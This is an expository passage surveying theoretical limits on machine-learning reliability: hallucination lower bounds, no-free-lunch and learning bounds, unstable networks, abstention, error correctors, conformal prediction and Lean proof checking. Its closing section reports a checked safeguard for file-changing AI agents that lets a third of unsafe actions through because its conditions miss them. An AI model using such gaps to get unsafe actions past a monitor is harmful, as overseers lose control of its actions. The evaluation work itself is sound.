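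The Bayes error depends on what the input contains. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Its input is "out of" for both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence doesn't have this problem, because its input includes "She" or "He".

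More information doesn't always help, because some real-world questions are unanswerable, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Others have an answer that no one can feasibly compute. For example, a message encrypted with a secure code has a definite original text, but recovering it without the key would take far too long.

### No free lunch

Even if every input has exactly one right answer and every training label is correct, the training examples give no information about other inputs unless the training method assumes some connection between the two.

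If a problem has eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the training sample contains five of them, the other three can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. Whatever a model predicts for those three, it makes no errors under one of these labellings, one error under three, two errors under three and three errors under one. The average is 12/8 = 1.5 errors, the same as for random guessing, so a training method that does better than guessing under some labellings must do worse under others.

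The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Suppose there are $2m$ equally likely inputs and the sample contains $m$ examples, so at least half of the inputs are missing from it. Averaged over all possible labellings, any model is wrong on half of the missing inputs, so its average error rate is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give the training method an expected error rate of 1/4 or more, even though a perfect classifier for that labelling exists. This holds for any $m$, so no sample size is large enough for every problem. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use the theorem to show that this is also true of language models.

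The theorem also covers ensembles, because training an ensemble is a training method. Data augmentation and continuity constraints can help by adding an assumption. In the example with eight inputs, suppose one of the three missing inputs is the mirror image of an input in the sample, and mirroring preserves labels. Then only four labellings are possible, and the expected number of errors falls from 1.5 to 1. However, the assumption has to come from knowledge of the problem, and if it is wrong, the model learns a wrong answer.

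The theorem gives equal weight to all labellings, most of which have no pattern. Real problems usually have a lot of structure, so the theorem doesn't imply that learning fails in practice.

### What learning bounds promise

A learning bound starts from an assumption about that structure. Suppose a developer knows that the right function is one of $N$ candidates, and picks one that fits all $n$ training examples. Any particular candidate with an error rate above $\epsilon$ fits them all with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The chance that at least one such candidate does so is therefore at most $N(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is less than $Ne^{-\epsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

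$$n\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

If the candidates differ in 20 yes-or-no settings, $N$ is about a million, and 1,686 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Testing one model chosen in advance would take about 300 examples. But a network with a million weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the same guarantee would take 1.1 billion examples. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate far above 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

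When there are infinitely many candidates, theorists replace $\ln N$ with a measure based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. If the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every case, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

Even on very simple problems, these bounds don't guarantee zero error. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" above some unknown cutoff. The examples show only that the cutoff lies between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes". Guessing the midpoint gives an average error rate of about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ examples, or one in 2,000 after 1,000 examples. The rate keeps falling as the sample grows, but no finite sample brings it to zero.

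There are exceptions. Two exact points determine a straight line, and a sample that contains every possible input leaves nothing to guess. But a random sample may miss some inputs, and the model may get those wrong if the sample doesn't determine their answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a language model must hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They assume that the training data contain no mistakes, that future questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others.

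The limit builds on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contain $N$ statements of birthdays, and that each statement is about person $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected share of statements about people who appear exactly once, and the expected probability that the next question is about someone who never appeared, are

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}.$$

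These differ by at most $1/N$, so we can use the people seen once to estimate how often the model will be asked about people it has never seen. A model that always answers can only guess those birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 times. In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so the model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors come from the people it never saw, and it may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once.

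A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", but the first stage of training, which fits the model to text, discourages this answer. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible false statements. They then test the classifier on a mix of statements, half of them true and drawn from the training distribution, and half false and chosen uniformly at random.

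Each false statement that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but more than $1/|\mathcal E|$ of what the language model produces. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up a share $m$ of the training distribution, and so $m/2$ of the test. If the model's probabilities match that distribution overall, about a share $m$ of its output must also consist of statements to which it gives low probability. When false statements greatly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that output is false. Adding the two kinds of error gives

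$$\text{model's error rate}\;\ge\;2\times(\text{classifier's error rate})-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-c,$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of true statements. The last term, $c$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution. Training tends to make $c$ small, because if the two differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

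For random facts, this leads to a limit that holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-c .$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and $w$ is the number of wrong answers to each question. With $s=20\%$, $w=364$ and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus $c$. With a million examples, this lower limit is only 7.7% minus $c$. Kalai and colleagues stress that the limit applies to base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Later training can make $c$ large, and a model that learns to abstain can have an error rate below the limit.

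To abstain at the right times, though, a model has to recognise which facts it knows. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory makes this difficult even when the training data are perfect and every statement outside a known list counts as false. They prove that when facts are random and rare among plausible statements, a model uses memory most efficiently under the usual loss by giving the same high confidence to every fact and to a share $q$ of false statements. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact.

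A program that stores a 10-bit fingerprint of each fact works similarly. It recognises every fact, but it also accepts about one false statement in 1,024, because that statement's fingerprint matches a stored one by chance. Each extra bit halves $q$ but never brings it to zero. No confidence threshold can remove these false statements without also removing the facts.

Guo and Li trained small networks on 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks did give some false strings as much confidence as real ones. When they trained Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model, on 10,000 ID numbers or book numbers, its use of memory came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical optimum. The limit applies to facts stored in the model's weights, so a model can avoid it by looking facts up in an outside database.

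### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broader claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They assume only that a model is a computer program that always produces an output, and they count any difference from the right answer as a hallucination.

Their proof lists the models in a class as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all possible inputs as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$. It then defines the right answers so that

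$$f(s_i)\neq h_i(s_i)\quad\text{for every } i .$$

Each model is therefore wrong on at least one input. Choosing $f(s_i)$ to differ from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$ makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. For example, $h_5$ is then wrong on $s_5$ and on every later input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats this argument and concludes that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain.

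The proof is valid, but it defines the right answers so that they contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that the answers to questions about medicine or history contradict the models in this way. In Xu and colleagues' construction, $f$ is computable, so a program outside the list could answer every question correctly. The result is therefore close to the no-free-lunch theorem in showing that no model can be right under every possible assignment of answers. It doesn't rule out a system that answers a particular set of questions without error, such as the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe.

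Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a single assignment of right answers makes every possible program wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they also show that errors on infinitely many inputs can be extremely rare. Suppose inputs are numbered from zero and input $i$ occurs with probability $1/2^{i+1}$. A model that is wrong on every input from number 20 onwards is wrong on infinitely many inputs, but its error rate is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

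They then prove that, for any assignment of right answers and any distribution of inputs, enough correct training data can make the error rate as low as desired, with as high a probability as desired. Their proof uses a program that only memorises its training examples, so the amount of data needed can be enormous. For example, if 99% of inputs have at most ten characters from a 27-character alphabet, their formula shows that about $2\times10^{19}$ examples are enough to get the error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. They also show that, without further assumptions, no method could succeed with far less data in the worst case. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, it comes from the data or the algorithm, and the computability argument does not explain it.

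*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) concerns confidence rather than truth. It proves that, under certain conditions, combining the contributions of a model's internal parts produces more confidence than the parts justify. An overconfident answer can still be correct, and Karpowicz notes that the theorems don't show that every model or every query must fail.

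### Detecting errors from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether a program could learn to tell if a model makes errors. The program receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would output any given statement. It also has a possibly infinite list of candidates for the complete set of true statements. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model ever outputs a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

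They prove that this is possible only when the program could also work out which candidate is the true set, and classical results show that it can rarely do so from true statements alone. For example, suppose the true set contains either every positive whole number or only those up to some limit, and the model outputs every positive whole number. The detector first sees the number 1 repeatedly. If the true set contained only 1, the model would be making errors, so the detector must eventually report errors. It then sees 2 until it reports errors again, then 3, and so on. The full sequence contains every positive whole number, so the true set does too and the model makes no errors, but the detector has wrongly reported errors infinitely many times.

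Labelled false statements make detection possible for any list of candidates. If every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, the detector can wait for a false one that the model would output. However, the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and a finding of "no errors" is always provisional, because the next false statement might be one that the model would output.

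### Accurate networks that are unstable

A network can also answer every training and test example correctly, yet change its answers to many of them when they are altered slightly. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove this in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, and show that accuracy alone can't distinguish such networks from stable ones.

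In their theorem, each input is a list of $n$ numbers between −1 and 1, with a label of 0 or 1. Inputs with different labels are always at least some fixed distance apart. The network calculates a score and answers 1 if the score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The loss depends only on this final answer and is zero when the answer matches the label. For a large family of data distributions, and $M$ training and test examples in total, they prove three things:

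- A network $f$ classifies all $M$ examples correctly but is unstable on nearly half of them. For any $q$ between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least $1-e^{-2q^2M}$, there are at least $\lfloor(1/2-q)M\rfloor$ examples $x$ for which some arbitrarily small change $\zeta$ gives $|f(x+\zeta)-f(x)|=1$.
- Another network $\tilde f$ with the same architecture also classifies every example correctly, and its answers stay the same for all changes up to a fixed size.
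- The weights of the two networks can be as close as desired. For any $\lambda>0$ there is such a pair with $\|\Theta(f)-\Theta(\tilde f)\|_\infty<\lambda$, where $\Theta$ is the list of all the numbers that training can adjust.

With 10,000 examples and $q=0.02$, for instance, $f$ is unstable on at least 4,800 of them with probability 99.97%.

The construction is easy to picture in two dimensions. Half of the examples have label 1 and lie at the corners of a square, $(\pm0.707,\pm0.707)$. The rest have label 0 and lie on the circle through those corners, at points where one coordinate is larger than 0.849 in size. The unstable network calculates

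$$F(x)=-\max(|x_1|-0.707,\,0)-\max(|x_2|-0.707,\,0),$$

which is zero inside the square and negative outside it. The network is right on every example, but the corners lie exactly on its decision boundary. A tiny random change keeps a corner inside the square only if both coordinates move inwards, so three changes in four flip the answer. In $n$ dimensions, the proportion is at least $1-1/2^n$, or 99.9% for $n=10$. The stable network uses 0.778 in place of 0.707, which leaves some room around each corner.

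Small weights don't solve the problem, because rescaling the scores doesn't change any answer. Multiplying $F$ by 0.01 makes its Lipschitz constant a hundred times smaller, but the corners still lie exactly on the boundary. The same scaling also brings the two networks closer together. The limits 0.707 and 0.778 differ by 0.071, but the corresponding numbers in the scaled networks differ by only 0.0007.

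A small Lipschitz constant helps only together with a margin. The score at each corner is zero, so this network would get no certificate there. Training that requires a minimum margin on every example, like that of Tsuzuku and colleagues, would also rule out this network. Adding 0.07 to $F$ would give every example a certified radius of about 0.05 and keep all the answers correct.

Data augmentation would also reveal this network's errors, since it gets most noisy copies of a corner wrong. But another network might fail only for changes in a few directions, which random copies could easily miss. Bastounis and colleagues note that ruling out instability would require checking every point in a ball around each example. No feasible number of copies can do this in high dimensions, by the covering argument above.

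There are good reasons to doubt that the theorem describes ordinary networks. It uses worst-case data, with half of the examples placed exactly where $f$ changes its answer, and real photographs don't lie at the corners of a cube. The theorem proves that an unstable network with zero loss exists, but not that training would find it. The usual training loss depends on the scores as well as the final answers, so moving the network's boundary away from the corners would lower the loss. The theorem also excludes networks that use classical sigmoid functions, which are smooth and S-shaped, between their layers.

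However, the theorem already assumes well-separated classes, so separation alone is not enough to avoid the problem. The two networks are equally accurate on the training and test data, so a developer can't tell which one they have even from a perfect score and has to measure stability separately. Ordinary training does produce unstable networks, such as the ResNet-56 that changed its answer when a picture moved by only 0.07, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

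Certifying that a network is stable on the available examples doesn't guarantee stability on future ones either. In another construction, Bastounis and colleagues move $k$ of the $2^n$ corners outwards, onto the boundary of the stable network. Each new example lands on one of these with probability $k/2^{n+1}$. For $n=20$ and $k=2{,}000$, this probability is about one in 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 examples has a 39% chance of containing none of them. A developer could then find the network stable at every available example even though it is unstable at about one in 1,000 future inputs.

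The $3/n$ rule limits how common such inputs can be, as long as the certified examples are random and played no part in training.

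## Guarantees from abstention and from checking

A system that can decline to answer may have a lower error rate than any system that always answers. In the previous section's example of two identical-looking snake species, a classifier that declines the ambiguous photographs could be right on all the others. Somebody else then has to deal with the photographs it declines.

### The trade between errors and answers

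The rule for when to decline goes back to work by Chow in 1957, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the most probable answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p<c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-c .$$

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), $c$ is 0.2, so the system answers only when $p$ is above 80%. It would decline to answer for the snake photographs, because the more likely answer is right only 70% of the time.

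*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains that Chow's rule solves the problem of when to abstain for someone who knows the true probabilities. Guo and Li's experiments showed that a model's own confidence is an imperfect substitute for those probabilities.

*Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) uses the terms coverage and selective risk for two measures of a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. A low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also known, because a system can achieve it by answering almost nothing.

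Under strong assumptions, the selective risk can be exactly zero. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the "perfect" selective classifier of El-Yaniv and Wiener, which is never wrong when it answers and answers as often as it can without risking an error. In the earlier problem with an unknown cutoff, the gap between the largest example labeled "no" and the smallest labeled "yes" contains about 0.2% of inputs on average after 1,000 examples. A system that declines to answer for inputs in that gap is right on all the others.

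This works only if the right answers follow a cutoff and every label is correct. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling, so for nearly every new input, two networks that fit the sample could give different answers. A system that answered only when all such networks gave the same answer would decline to answer almost every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a method that limits an ordinary network's selective risk with a chosen level of confidence. It searches for a threshold on the network's own confidence above which the network makes few enough errors on labelled examples. Suppose a developer has 5,000 fresh examples and finds a threshold above which the network answers 3,000 of them without an error. If the developer had chosen that threshold in advance, the $3/n$ rule would limit the selective risk to 0.10%. But trying 13 thresholds requires the same kind of correction as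 testing 13 models, which raises the limit to about 0.19%.

That limit applies to the answered inputs as a group, and only while they come from the same distribution, which they did not in the CLINC tests described earlier.

### An error corrector with proved detection rates

Tyukin and colleagues leave an existing classifier unchanged and add a small program, called a corrector, that accepts or rejects each of its answers. A developer builds one as follows:

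1. Run the classifier on labelled examples that played no part in its training. For each class it predicts, separate its right answers from its errors.
2. Choose a rule that turns the classifier's internal activity into a single score, preferably one that is higher for right answers than for errors.
3. Decide what share $\Delta$ of the known errors to catch, and set the threshold so that this share of them score at or below it.
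4. Reject any new answer that scores at or below the threshold, and accept the rest.

Let $M_-$ be the number of known errors for a class, $M_+$ the number of known right answers, and $a$ the share of those right answers that the threshold would reject. Tyukin and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{wrong})\;\ge\;\max_{0<\varepsilon<\Delta}\;(\Delta-\varepsilon)\big(1-2e^{-2M_-\varepsilon^2}\big),$$

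$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})\;\ge\;1-\min_{0<\varepsilon\le1}\big(a+\varepsilon+2e^{-2M_+\varepsilon^2}\big).$$

Both follow from a standard inequality about samples. In a sample of size $M$, the share scoring below any given threshold differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. The developer can choose the $\varepsilon$ that gives the best result.

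With 100 known errors and $\Delta=0.9$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15. The corrector then catches a new error with probability at least 0.75 × 0.978, or about 0.73. With 1,000 known errors, this lower bound rises to 0.84. If the threshold also rejects 20% of 1,000 known right answers, the corrector accepts a new right answer with probability at least 0.74.

The bounds alone do not determine what fraction of accepted answers are wrong, because that also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the corrector catches 73% of errors and accepts 74% of right answers. About 4% of accepted answers are wrong if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and about 27% if it is wrong half the time.

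Tyukin and colleagues tested their corrector on a classifier that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types of vessel. The classifier alone was right on about 42% of the 887 test pictures. With the corrector, it answered only 157 of them and was right on 108, or 69%. The corrector rejected about nine in ten of the wrong answers, but also about seven in ten of the right ones.

For two of the five types, the corrector accepted a larger share of errors than the theoretical limit. It accepted 7 of 12 errors (58%) where the limit was 39%, and 11 of 15 (73%) where the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the small samples explain this. But the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because the theorem requires scores chosen independently of the pictures used to set the thresholds. They had so few labelled pictures that they used the same ones to build the scores.

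A corrector can also replace an answer instead of rejecting it. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained one program to detect likely errors from a classifier's output probabilities and another to recognise the dangerous ones, such as calling a malignant skin lesion benign. When both programs flagged an answer, the system switched to the most probable diagnosis in the opposite category. This reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% on skin lesions and 12.6% on prostate tissue. These are measured reductions rather than proved bounds, and only about half to two thirds of the answers flagged as errors were wrong.

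### Learning from a single error

Earlier correctors needed only one known error but relied on a property of high-dimensional data. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) treats the state of an AI system on each input as a list of $n$ numbers. If the numbers are independent and bounded, with an average of zero, two unrelated lists are almost at right angles when $n$ is large.

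Take 1,000 numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1. Multiplying each number in the error's list by itself and adding up the results gives about 333. Multiplying each by the corresponding number in an unrelated list gives a sum that is typically within about 11 of zero. A corrector can therefore flag any input for which the sum exceeds 80% of 333. For $M$ correct cases, the probability that this test flags the error and none of them is at least

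$$1-e^{-2n(0.2)^2/9}-M e^{-n(0.8)^2/18}.$$

With 9,999 correct cases, the formula gives about 99.99% for $n=1{,}000$ and 70% for $n=300$. For $n=100$ it gives a negative value, which guarantees nothing, although the test may still work.

Because of the same geometry, such a corrector can catch only errors that resemble those it was built from. A new error unrelated to the known one is also almost at right angles to it, so the test misses the new error.

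Real data may also form dense clusters, which breaks the assumption about independent numbers. Gorban and colleagues therefore proved further separation theorems for clustered data and proposed using several correctors together. The 2024 method works without high dimensions or any particular distribution, but it needs dozens or hundreds of labelled errors instead of one.

### Conformal prediction

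Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the model has not trained on and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The developer takes the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each example and ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 0.15, the set for a new input contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

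A new example from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, where the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives a photograph 55% for "cat", 30% for "fox" and little for anything else, the set is {cat, fox}. If it gives 97% for "cat", the set is {cat}. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets will usually be larger and less useful.

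The same counting argument improves the corrector's guarantee. The chance that a new error scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of 100 known errors is at least 90/101, or about 89%. The bound of Tyukin and colleagues gives only 73% because their inequality has to hold for all thresholds at once.

The 90% is an average over possible samples of calibration examples as well as over inputs. For one particular sample of 99 examples, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't apply to each input individually. Suppose common diseases make up 90% of a clinic's cases and a group of rare diseases makes up the rest. If the prediction sets always contain the right diagnosis for the common diseases and never for the rare ones, they meet the 90% guarantee but are useless to every patient with a rare disease. A developer with enough labelled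 examples can calibrate each known group separately, but can't do the same for a single patient, because that would require many labelled cases identical to theirs.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee too. If the rare diseases rise to 30% of cases, the same sets are right only 70% of the time.

A system can also use conformal prediction to decide when to abstain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a system that abstains whenever the prediction set is empty or too large. But the original guarantee doesn't apply to the answers that remain. Suppose 80% of the sets contain one answer, and the other 20% contain several and always include the right one. If 90% of all the sets include the right answer, the single answers are right only 87.5% of the time. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a certificate that accounts for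 this selection.

### Fixed rules for chosen inputs

Sometimes a developer knows what the output must be for particular inputs. Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues (2026), in *CG4AI*, enforce such rules with an ensemble. Its output is a weighted average of its members' outputs, so each rule becomes a simple condition on the weights. If one model gives the right label for a picture a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, a weight $\lambda$ on the better model satisfies

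$$0.3(1-\lambda)+0.8\lambda>0.5$$

whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The ensemble then labels that picture correctly. With many rules, a standard optimisation method looks for weights that satisfy them all. If there are none, the program trains another model, with more emphasis on the rules that are hardest to satisfy, and tries again.

Magnouche and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with very small networks. In one experiment, the ensemble satisfied its rules for all 1,000 training pictures and classified 85.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 77.3% for a single network. Its guarantee did not cover the new pictures. Another version reached its limit of 400 models with only 69.7% of the rules satisfied. The method also enforces mistaken rules in the same way as correct ones. In one test, the researchers deliberately made the ensemble label chosen pictures of a 3 as a 2.

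Some rules have to hold for infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that routes internet traffic must not overload a link under any pattern of demand. Magnouche and colleagues search for a pattern that breaks the rule, add it to the list of patterns the program must handle, and repeat. Their usual search can miss a violation, so finding none doesn't prove that the rule always holds. An exact search is possible for certain small networks.

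### Checking a proof

A model doesn't have to be reliable when a computer can check its output completely. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

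The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. People can miss such steps. The first version of Andrew Wiles's proof, in 1993, contained an error, and he needed Richard Taylor's help to complete it (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*).

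Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, ran the check himself. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, reports that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's main mathematical library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard learned a great deal about what AI can now formalise, but little about the theorem, because he was already 99.9% sure that its proof was sound.

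The check guarantees only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. This version is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) confirms that the version Claude proved includes the condition. Asher, who used AI agents to compare selected parts of the proof with the mathematical literature, also found that some intermediate results and definitions differ from those in the published papers. The proof therefore establishes the theorem but does not certify every published step towards it.

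The statement of Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, from October 2026, is short but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, though he considers the successful proof strong evidence that they are right. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code that month, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

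A valid Lean proof also doesn't establish that a written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. An AI translating a flawed argument can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing.

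### Errors in the checker

The kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving the report. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

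Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in how it handled text. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Lean's developers responded by proving a property of the checker itself. Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is free of contradiction, provided that standard set theory is too. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust. Users can run a proof through several checkers and look for disagreements. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of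 the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

These measures make a false proof very unlikely to pass, but they take computing power. The largest Lean project that de Moura mentions has more than 50 million lines, and some proposed libraries would exceed a billion. The current way of running independent checkers doesn't work at that scale.

### Tasks without a specification

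Mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish, but nobody has formally defined a fair summary, a correct diagnosis or good advice. For most everyday tasks, a checker therefore has no complete specification to check the output against.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to certify some of the computations around a language model, without attempting to prove that the model's answers are true. One certificate applies to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Software splits an answer into separate claims, and a model judges whether the documents support or contradict each one. Lean proves that the system blocks any answer in which the contradicted claims carry more than a set weight. In a test with contradictions added on purpose, the system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers.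 A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all.

The proof covers the blocking rule but not the model's judgments about the documents. A false claim can still pass if the model misjudges the documents or if the documents are false.

Koomullil also tested certificates for AI agents that change files. The agent proposes an action, and a small checked program permits it only if it meets stated conditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions introduced in the experiment, below the target of 95% but above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden commands. The program blocked no harmless actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the conditions didn't cover them.
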